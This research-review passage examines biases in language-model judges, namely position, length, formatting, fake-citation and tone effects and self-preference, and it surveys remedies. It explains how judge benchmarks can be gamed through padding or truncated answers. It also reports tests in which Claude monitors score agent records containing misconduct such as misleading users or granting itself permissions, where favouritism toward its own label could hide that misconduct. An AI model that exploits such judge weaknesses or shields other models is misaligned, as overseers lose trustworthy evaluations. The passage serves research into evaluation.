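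Averaging usually improves accuracy. For the 50 open judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram tested on eight benchmarks, it raised average agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5%. The exception was LLMBar, where position bias had masked a bias towards length. The tie rule has shown smaller benefits. In another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared it with single verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs. Agreement with people rose by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

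A judge can pick the same answer in both orders and still be wrong. In the experiment by Shaik and colleagues, the four judges chose the correct answer on only 60% to 69% of these stable pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with known answers. On the unstable pairs, a judge picks each answer once, so it is right exactly half the time.

Judging every pair in both orders roughly doubles the computation required. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) suggests swapping only pairs that are nearly tied, where position bias is strongest. To find vulnerable pairs without a second run, Shaik and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each judge's internal activations just before the verdict. Given one pair whose verdict would flip after a swap and one whose verdict would not, the classifier ranked the flipping pair as riskier 62% to 85% of the time, depending on the judge. It did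 better than a classifier based on the judge's stated confidence, token probabilities and choice, together with the lengths of the answers. The researchers did not test how much judging this would save.

Analysts can also estimate a judge's lean toward one position statistically, as long as the order varies across comparisons. *OSCAR* (2026) fits a log-odds model like the one above, with a separate position term for each judge. Leaving out this term can make a strongly biased judge look unable to tell good answers from bad. In one calculation, a judge with a true sensitivity to quality of 1 and a position effect of 4 appeared to have a sensitivity of 0.08. On MT-Bench, adding the term changed the top-ranked model from Claude-v1 to GPT-4, which human voters also ranked first.

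### Position bias in 2026 models

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 by swapping the order of the answers. They measured position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins that went to the first answer. If there are no ties, this distance is half the size of Shi and colleagues' preference fairness.

| Judge | Position bias on MT-Bench, percentage points |
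|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 |

Newer models are not always less biased, since GPT-5.4 leaned more than GPT-4o. A judge can also be biased even if its verdicts are stable, as with Qwen 3 8B, which had the largest bias and the highest reliability across repeated runs (0.992). The bias figures measure only the net lean, so a judge would score well if its contradictory verdicts favoured the first and second answers equally often. For the 16 judges with repeated runs, the median share of verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's share rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became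 more consistent on the harder questions.

Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so the results may not apply to judges that reason before answering. Earlier evidence on written reasoning is mixed. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that did not write out their reasoning had fewer extreme differences between the two answer orders, but the average difference was sometimes larger.

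Other tasks give different rankings of the same models. On SummEval, a collection of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 comparisons in which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries. The model chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of these comparisons, and the first in both orders in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference for either position on the same data. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on answers that contained advertising. Most favoured the second version, Llama 4 Maverick favoured the first, and only GPT-5.4 had no clear preference in either of the two test conditions. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026), four models compared dictionary definitions in 8,000 trials, and the first definition won 65.7% of the time.

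Soumik described position bias as negligible in five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, but the test used two identical answers and allowed ties. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had found that their judges always called identical answers a tie but showed strong position bias when the answers were only similar. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports the same contrast in newer judges. They returned only ties for identical plain answers, but the order affected their verdicts when one answer had what looked like citations. GPT-5.5, which did not judge the identical answers, picked the answer with citations 2.7 percentage points more often in one order than in the other.

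### Causes inside the model

Zheng and colleagues suspected that position bias comes from the training data or from the way these models process text from left to right, but did not test either explanation. Mukherjee and Sitaram later traced part of the bias to attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ranked the heads by their contribution to position bias and switched off the highest-ranked ones while the judge was running. This reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen heads. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%.

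A large part of the bias remained, and the experiment does not explain how training produced these heads. Shaik and colleagues' classifier detects signs of an approaching flip in the activations before the judge writes its verdict, but this information may not affect the verdict. Both methods require access to a model's internals, so outside researchers cannot use them to test the explanation on closed models such as GPT-5.4.

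## Judges that favour long and well-formatted answers

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour a longer answer more than its content justifies. It is harder to measure than position bias because a longer answer often does contain more. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem with a "repetitive list" test, which pads an answer with a paraphrase of its own list. In tests on 23 MT-Bench answers, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 in two.

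### The AlpacaEval leaderboard

AlpacaEval ranks chatbots by their answers to 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users asked an early chatbot demo. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that it prefers the chatbot's answer. The average of these probabilities is the chatbot's win rate. The designers randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because the people in their data favoured longer answers too.

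Models could therefore score higher by writing longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) told models either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible while still including the necessary information. The baseline model's detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3% against its ordinary answers, while its concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%.

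### Setting the length term to zero

Dubois and colleagues asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. To estimate this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and an instruction $x$, with answers $z_m$ and $z_b$, the probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is

$$q = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

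The difference $\theta_m - \theta_b$ measures how good the model is overall compared with the baseline. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values let that difficulty affect the two models differently.

The middle term is the effect of length. It divides the difference in length by the standard deviation of such differences and applies $\tanh$, which makes the effect level off as the difference grows. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as 0.96, so length beyond that adds little. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$, which the regression estimates separately for each model, measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length.

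The correction keeps all the other fitted values and sets the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term:

$$\text{corrected win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m-\theta_b+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\big)\big].$$

A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and exchanging model and baseline still turns a win rate of 30% into one of 70%.

In March 2024, Snorkel's version of the open model Mistral had a raw win rate of 34.9%, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's. For a rough calculation, we can treat this as the result on a single typical instruction, so the log-odds of winning are $\log(0.349/0.651) = -0.623$. If the length term adds 0.224, removing it leaves −0.847, which corresponds to the corrected win rate of 30.0%.

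| Model | Answer length relative to baseline | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 29.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 56% | 15.8% | 30.2% |
| Snorkel's Mistral | 128% | 34.9% | 30.0% |

Before the correction, Snorkel's model ranked above Claude 3 Opus and won more than twice as often as the older GPT-4. Afterwards it was well behind Claude 3 Opus and level with the older GPT-4. The models that dropped the most places were open models that had gone through preference training, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's bias towards long answers. The correction also made the baseline's win rate depend much less on its instructions, ranging from 41.9% when it was told to be concise to 51.6% when it was told to be verbose.

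A developer can game the correction by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters, because the regression then attributes their losses to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with answers from GPT-4, the truncated set had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a corrected win rate of 25.9%. Adding a penalty that keeps $\phi_{m,b}$ small reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

### When length is quality

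The main objection to such corrections is that extra length sometimes makes an answer better. A worked solution to a mathematics problem is longer than a bare result and usually more useful. Arena, which runs Chatbot Arena, acknowledges this problem in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, where it adjusts human votes for length and formatting. An analysis of existing votes cannot fully separate a preference for longer answers from a preference for the useful content that can make them longer.

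AlpacaEval's correction has the same weakness. The regression estimates $\phi_{m,b}$ from how a model's chances of winning vary with the length of its answers. If the model writes more when it has more to contribute, the length term absorbs some of that benefit and the correction removes it. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* supports this objection. It divides the win rate into desirability, which covers length-independent qualities such as correctness, and information mass, the amount of information in an answer. In its experiments, length affected verdicts through information mass. Instead of using the regression, the paper compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

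The correction brought the ranking closer to people's preferences. For the 38 models that were also on Chatbot Arena, the rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means the same order. If the correction had mostly removed real quality, the correlation should have fallen. A simpler correction, which averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones, reached 0.95.

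The evidence for an improvement is inconclusive, since the increase to 0.98 had a p-value of 0.07. If the improvement is real, the correction removes more bias than quality on average, although it could still be unfair to a particular model. Arena voters may also favour length for its own sake, which this check would not detect.

### Judges and people on the same answers

Comparing human and model verdicts on the same pairs of answers shows how much of the preference for length is specific to model judges. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, November 2026) makes this comparison on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator picked the better answer or declared a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve model judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then assessed each pair with the answers in both orders.

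On average, the judges favoured the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people did in 60.2%. People therefore shared most of the judges' preference for length. The excess over people's preference was 11.3 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 9.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, 6.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured longer answers slightly less than people did, but they often failed to return a valid verdict. The last column of the table leaves out these two and Llama 3.1 8B, which had the same problem.

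| Language | People favouring the longer answer | Judges' excess, all twelve (points) | Judges' excess, nine reliable judges (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian | 52.7% | +8.9 | +9.7 |
| Spanish | 53.6% | +8.9 | +10.8 |
| Urdu | 63.9% | +8.1 | +10.7 |
| English | 53.9% | +7.5 | +8.2 |
| French | 60.5% | +3.1 | +5.2 |
| Yoruba | 59.5% | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Hindi | 77.0% | −2.8 | +0.4 |

The Hindi annotators favoured longer answers so often that the judges could not have done so much more often. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing these differences to the languages, because the sets also differ in size and, for English, in the tasks and the models that wrote the answers.

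Among the criteria, the excess was largest for naturalness, at 6.5 points, and smallest for relevance, at 1.4. It was 6.2 points for both truthfulness and safety, partly because judges declared far fewer ties than people, who did so in 94.6% of safety comparisons and 72.4% of truthfulness comparisons. When the annotator saw a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

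In comparisons of overall quality, judges and people favoured the longer answer about equally often when the lengths differed by less than 25%. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges favoured the longer one more often than people did, by 9.1 points. This gap does not isolate the effect of length, since a judge that gave more weight to detail than people do would produce the same result. Each pair had only one annotator, so some of the disagreement may reflect individual taste.

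Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in their 2026 test of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where every judge scored below 0.011. They used one set of judging instructions and one measure based on the difference in length, and they caution against generalising from the result. GPT-4o mini had the highest bias score and also the largest excess in PRIMEAPE.

### Formatting and attempts to correct it

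Researchers can test whether a judge favours length or formatting by giving it pairs of answers with the same content, which an unbiased judge would call ties. Soumik used such pairs in 2026 to compare several bias corrections on five judges. To make the length pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 short answers without adding facts. To make the formatting pairs, it wrote the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation for headings, bullet points and bold text.

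The bias score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other version. The table gives length scores for a plain prompt, a prompt that requires step-by-step reasoning, and a combined method that adds marks on five criteria and an order swap. The formatting scores are for the plain prompt only.

| Judge | Length, plain | Length, step by step | Length, combined | Formatting, plain |
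|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama. None of the corrections reduced length bias in all five judges, and the two in the table made GPT-4o prefer longer answers, which it had not done before. Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. With the plain prompt, the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time, so those that favoured filler could still detect when an answer was more complete.

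Step-by-step reasoning reduced formatting bias most consistently, but only partly. It lowered the bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. The combined method barely helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and raised Claude's score to 0.73. Swapping the order alone changed formatting scores by at most 0.06, as expected, since it doesn't change the text of either answer.

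Soumik also measured whether the corrections made verdicts more accurate. The next table gives the smallest and largest change among the five judges, in percentage points. Many of the individual changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

| Correction | Agreement with people on MT-Bench | Accuracy on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|
| Order swap, contradictions count as ties | +0.7 to +4.7 | −11.1 to −1.5 |
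| Marks on five criteria | −1.0 to +2.2 | −8.0 to +2.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.2 to +7.3 | 0 to +13.0 |
| Combined method | −0.5 to +11.5 | −13.0 to +4.0 |

The order swap did badly on LLMBar because one answer in every pair is better, so a tie is always wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 gained most from the combined method on MT-Bench and from step-by-step reasoning on LLMBar.

Judges might prefer formatted text because it is easier to read. In a small check on 30 of the pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough, because one of the two people was Soumik and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions but showed no preference in creative writing. Headings and lists may make technical answers better,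 in which case part of the measured bias there is a judgement of quality.

### Citations and tone

Other surface features can also change verdicts. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a model edit one answer in a pair while keeping its meaning, then counted how often six judges changed their verdict. They also repeated the original comparison to see how many verdicts change by chance.

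ChatGPT, the weakest judge, changed 33.8% of its verdicts when an invented citation was added to the weaker answer, compared with about 9% when the answers stayed the same. For GPT-4 Turbo, the figures were 15.4% and 14.4%. Invented books and quotations swayed the judges more than invented web addresses. In some written explanations, the judge gave the fake citation as a reason for its choice.

Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone changed between 20% and 35% of verdicts, compared with at most 3% by chance. Judges usually preferred the answer without emotion, and a fearful tone hurt an answer's chances most. Ye and colleagues did not test a confident tone. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, the reward model scored persuasive falsehoods above corrections far less often when the correction came with an explanation, so it may have been rewarding detail as much as confidence.

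Padding changed between 2% and 12% of verdicts, but Ye and colleagues padded only the weaker answer. A judge biased against padding would look unbiased on this test, because the padding would only confirm its choice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff therefore also padded the better answer in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), and did the same with fake citations. They counted a judge as biased only if the edit clearly changed more than 5% of its verdicts beyond those that change by chance.

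All five 2026 language models tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were biased against the better answer when it was padded, choosing it less often. Zheng and colleagues had found the opposite in 2023. Emotional tone and fake citations on the better answer also still affected these judges. The padding result may not reflect bias, however. Both answers in each pair were correct and complete, and the better one was better because it was clearer. Padding makes an answer less clear, so the judges may have been responding to a real loss of quality.

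## Models that prefer their own summaries

A judge shows self-preference when it favours text it generated. Zheng and colleagues (2023) could not tell whether their judges did this. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found self-preference in three models and proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Judges may instead favour any text they find predictable, which usually includes their own. Later experiments suggest that predictability is not the whole explanation, but they have not established that recognition is the cause.

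### Two questions about the same summaries

Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 news articles and their human-written summaries from each of two datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised the same articles, in one sentence for XSUM and in three or four short lines for CNN/DailyMail. The researchers gave all the summaries the same punctuation and capitalisation so that formatting would not reveal the author.

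The researchers then asked each model which summary was better and which one it had written. In the pairwise version, a model saw its own summary next to one by a person or another model, without author names. All three models had a position bias, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the token probabilities. Swapping the order made GPT-4 reverse its preference in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%.

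In the single-text version, a model saw one summary at a time, rated it from 1 to 5 and answered whether it was the author. GPT-4 nearly always answered no, even for its own summaries, while the other two models tended to answer yes for every summary. The researchers therefore compared the probability of a yes for two summaries of the same article. If GPT-4's probability of answering yes is 4% for its own summary and 2% for Llama 2's, its recognition score for the pair is 4/(4 + 2), or 67%. Only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any useful degree in this version.

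The models recognized their own summaries more easily when shown two summaries side by side. GPT-4 picked out its own 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries from human ones but not from those of the other two models. All three models were best at telling their own summaries from human ones, and they also preferred their own most strongly over human ones.

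A model may prefer its own summaries because they are better. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings to check this, but they could compare two models' verdicts on the same pairs of summaries. If GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed about quality and GPT-4 gave its own summaries a 60% chance of being better, GPT-3.5 would give its own 40%, and the two figures would add up to 100%. The sum was above 100% for every pair of models, so on some articles both models preferred their own summaries.

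Results from other tasks were less consistent. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 test on short fables in which GPT-4 was worse than GPT-3.5 at recognising its own text, and worse than random guessing. They also cite a question-answering study by Koo and others (2023) that found less self-preference in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, where Panickssery and colleagues had found more.

### Training models to recognise themselves

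If recognition causes self-preference, making a model better at recognising its own text should make it favour that text more. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, training each model to identify the summary it had written. They kept the other 500 articles in each dataset for testing. Both models reached over 90% accuracy at recognising their own summaries.

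Across the versions of a model, self-preference rose roughly linearly with self-recognition. Training on one dataset also raised both scores on the other, although the two datasets call for different kinds of summary.

Fine-tuning might have increased self-preference for reasons unrelated to self-recognition, such as by making the models more confident in every comparison. As controls, the researchers trained other versions to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and others to always answer "1" or to answer at random. These versions showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference, and none developed strong self-preference without similarly strong self-recognition.

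Training on length could raise both scores at once, which weakens this result as evidence. Panickssery and colleagues argue that this would not refute their hypothesis, because if a model recognises its text by length, then length is part of how recognition works. That is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, since almost any feature that links the two scores could count as a cue for recognition.

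The causation could also run the other way, with a model claiming to have written whichever summary it thinks is better. The researchers checked whether the fine-tuned models had become better writers, which is one version of this concern. They excluded some fine-tuned models whose output had broken down. Judges gave the remaining models' new summaries an average preference of 0.46 against the originals, slightly below an even split.

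The scores for individual summaries are less conclusive. On XSUM, before any fine-tuning, Llama 2's confidence that it had written a summary had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its confidence that the summary was better. Yet Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of the other models. A model's answers about which summary it wrote and which is better can therefore match even when it cannot recognize its own text, perhaps because it labels the summary it prefers as its own.

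In another experiment, the researchers labeled each summary with an author's name, either correctly or with the names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summary labeled with their own name, even when the other author had written it. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence for a causal link. Controls can rule out only the alternatives that someone has thought of, and the researchers thought a full test would need tools for tracing a model's internal workings that did not yet exist. Their claim also concerns a model's general ability to recognise its own summaries, so it does not establish that a judge prefers a particular summary because it recognised that one.

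### A preference for predictable text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler explanation in which authorship plays no part. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. For an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right).$$

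A model that gives every token in a text a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2 on that text, and one that gives every token 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. A model writes by picking tokens to which it assigns high probability, so it usually has low perplexity on its own text. A judge that scores low-perplexity text higher will therefore tend to score its own text higher, even if it can't identify the author.

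Wataoka and colleagues first measured self-preference against human votes from Chatbot Arena. Their measure is the difference between two rates of agreement with people:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks own} \mid \text{people pick own}) - P(\text{judge picks other} \mid \text{people pick other})$$

GPT-4 agreed with people 94% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference, a bias of 0.52, was the highest of the eight judges. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also clearly favoured their own answers, while three of the weaker models undervalued theirs.

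The researchers then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared how often judges and people picked the first answer in each group. Four of six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models in a follow-up. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six models treated pairs that included their own answer the same as pairs that did not, so for these models it seemed not to matter whether they had written the text.

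The analysis leaves out the judge with the strongest self-preference because OpenAI did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The explanation also poorly fits the Open Assistant project's Pythia-based model, which favoured predictable answers more than people did but undervalued its own.

### Which observations separate the two explanations

Both explanations predict that a judge will usually favour its own text. They differ in less ordinary cases:

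| Case | If recognition drives the preference | If predictability drives it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's own text and another text are equally predictable | The judge still favours its own | No preference |
| The judge does not recognise its own text | No preference | The judge still favours it if it is predictable |
| Another author's text is highly predictable | No preference, unless the judge mistakes it for its own | The judge favours it |
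| The same text carries a different author label | The score may change | The score stays the same |

The two causes can also overlap. A model might recognise its own writing because the text is predictable to it, much as many programs for detecting machine-written text rely on perplexity. Comparing only equally predictable texts would then also remove part of the recognition effect.

Pombal, Rei and Martins examined the first two cases in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), using nine open judges. They sorted all outputs by perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text was to each judge, and calculated a ratio that exceeds 1 when a judge favours its own outputs. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on coding problems but only 1.03 on health questions. Perplexity therefore did not account for all the self-preference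 on code, though a judge's own outputs may still have been the most predictable within that quarter.

The judges also had to guess which outputs were their own. Self-preference depended strongly on the guess, especially on the coding problems, where the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that a judge recognised. The recognition explanation predicts this, but recognised outputs may differ from the rest in other ways, such as length. In the same experiments, self-preference grew with output length on both coding and health questions.

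Predictability also explains only part of judges' preferences between texts in different languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference for an answer and the answer's relative perplexity. Squaring these figures shows that perplexity accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. When the difference in perplexity was the same, the language of the answers still affected the verdict.

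Researchers can also test whether recognition causes self-preference by disguising a text's author. Panickssery and colleagues suggested paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognised it, and Mahbub and Feng (2026) have studied such disguises as a remedy for self-preference. However, a paraphrase usually also makes the text less predictable to the model that wrote it, so a drop in self-preference could come from either the loss of recognition or the higher perplexity. To separate the two, researchers would need paraphrases that hide the author without changing perplexity.

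Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' prose altogether. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences. Their choices differed enough that a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

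After adjustment for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, the eight judges that used the scale properly scored their own selections an average of just 0.003 points higher. Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the predictability explanation, since a model's own choices should be the most familiar to it. But they inferred familiarity from the pattern of choices, and a familiar set of story ingredients is not the same as a low-perplexity text. The result also fits the recognition explanation, because the judges may not have recognised their own selections without any writing style to go by.

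### Changing the judge's activations

Researchers can also intervene on the judge model's internals. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries of XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's. A panel of three models from other families voted on which summary was better. If the panel preferred GPT-3.5's summary and Llama chose its own, the researchers counted Llama's choice as unjustified.

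The researchers tried to correct such choices with steering vectors, lists of numbers added to a model's activations while it runs. They made one kind by taking the difference between the average activations behind unbiased and biased verdicts. For the other, they used an optimiser to adjust the numbers until the desired verdict became likely. They built both kinds from prompts that hid the summaries' authors and from prompts that named them, and compared the vectors with fine-tuning by the direct preference method of Rafailov and colleagues. The table shows the share of verdicts that each method changed.

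| Method | Unjustified choices of own summary | Justified choices of own summary | Correct choices of the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors named | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, authors named | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

An ideal correction would change every verdict in the first column and none in the other two. A judge that always rejected its own summary would score 100%, 100% and 0%, and the averaged vectors come close to that. They mostly made Llama reject its own summary, whether or not it was the better one. Fine-tuning corrected only half as many unjustified choices as the vectors did, but it changed far fewer verdicts that should have stayed the same. Adding a reminder about self-preference to the prompt corrected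 none of the unjustified choices.

The experiment shows that simple changes to activations can alter self-preference, but it does not identify the cause. The vectors came from biased and unbiased verdicts, so they could reflect self-recognition, predictability or a preference for a certain style. Barzdukas and colleagues cite work by Ackerman and Nina Panickssery (2025) that controlled self-recognition in a Llama 3 model with similar vectors. Suppressing self-recognition this way and then measuring self-preference would test more directly whether one causes the other.

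### Tests that change only the label

Anthropic often uses Claude models to review the behaviour of other Claude models, so a judge that scored them too leniently could hide misconduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a test for this bias. Claude models read records of an AI agent at work and scored them for safety on a ten-point scale. In some of the records, the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributed the record either to Claude or to another frontier model, and the difference between the two scores measured the bias.

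An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured records with the Claude label by less than 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured them by less than 0.2 points. The bias was more noticeable in Claude Haiku 4.5, especially when the prompt reminded the model that it was Claude.

Anthropic has since repeated the test. Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports no significant bias but mentions that Claude Opus 4.7 had shown some. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no section on the test. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes that model as the first since Opus 4.7 with a clear bias, though of only 0.1 points.

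These small figures are compatible with a strong preference for one's own text. As a simplification, suppose that a judge's score is a sum of three parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + \text{effect of the judge's affinity for the text} + \text{effect of the label}$$

Affinity covers anything in the text itself that appeals to a particular judge, including predictability and signs that the judge wrote it. Anthropic's test compares a judge's scores for the same record under two labels, so quality and affinity cancel out and only the effect of the label remains. The main experiment by Panickssery and colleagues compares different texts without labels, so it measures affinity together with any difference in quality.

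Anthropic took the records from a small model that was not among the judges, so that no judge could recognise its own work. A judge could therefore score close to zero on this test and still favour its own writing elsewhere. Hiding author names would prevent bias caused by the label, but a judge could still prefer its own writing without knowing who wrote it.

In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, judges did not favour their own story selections when the author was hidden, but labels changed their scores. The researchers paired selections that a judge had scored about equally and presented each one either as "your own selection" or as the work of another language model. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on the seven-point scale than those labelled as another model's, while the true author made almost no difference. Six of the ten judges raised the scores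 of selections labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 did only the first, and GPT-5.5 only the second.

Predictability cannot easily explain this result, because the selection was the same under both labels. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) likewise reports that models rate work more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own. But a judge that responds to an authorship label may still be unable to recognise its own text without one.

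The size of the label effect depends on the task. Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, after a separate model had rewritten them all in a common style. The judges' own label raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale. It raised the marks for novelty and excitement but lowered the mark for feasibility. As a share of the full scale, the effect was about 7% for the story selections and 2% for the proposals, compared with 1% for Mythos 5.1 in Anthropic's test. A label may matter less when the judge is assessing clear misconduct than when it is judging a matter of taste.

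The wording of the label may also matter. Chae and colleagues named no models, whereas Anthropic's prompt named Claude. In an experiment by Saraf and others (2025), the name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them across three commercial judges. A Claude model that favours records labelled "Claude" might therefore be responding partly to the name's reputation.

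## How much self-preference remains once quality is controlled

A judge that often picks its own answers may write better ones. It may also pick its own worse answers by mistake, because these tend to be on the questions it finds hardest. Since 2025, researchers have tried to control for both effects. Doing so removes most of the self-preference in earlier results, but some remains, mainly in larger models. Results for newer models differ on how common self-preference is, and some judges seem to prefer other models' answers.

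### Choosing a wrong answer over a right one

Questions with known answers show whether a judge is right to prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice factual questions (MMLU) and short Python programming tasks checked by tests (MBPP+). Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders and gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning.

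If exactly one of the two answers is correct, a judge's preference for its own is legitimate when its own is the correct one and harmful when the other is. Chen, Wei and colleagues calculated two figures from such pairs:

$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge picks its own answer and is right}}{\text{pairs where the judge picks its own answer}}$$

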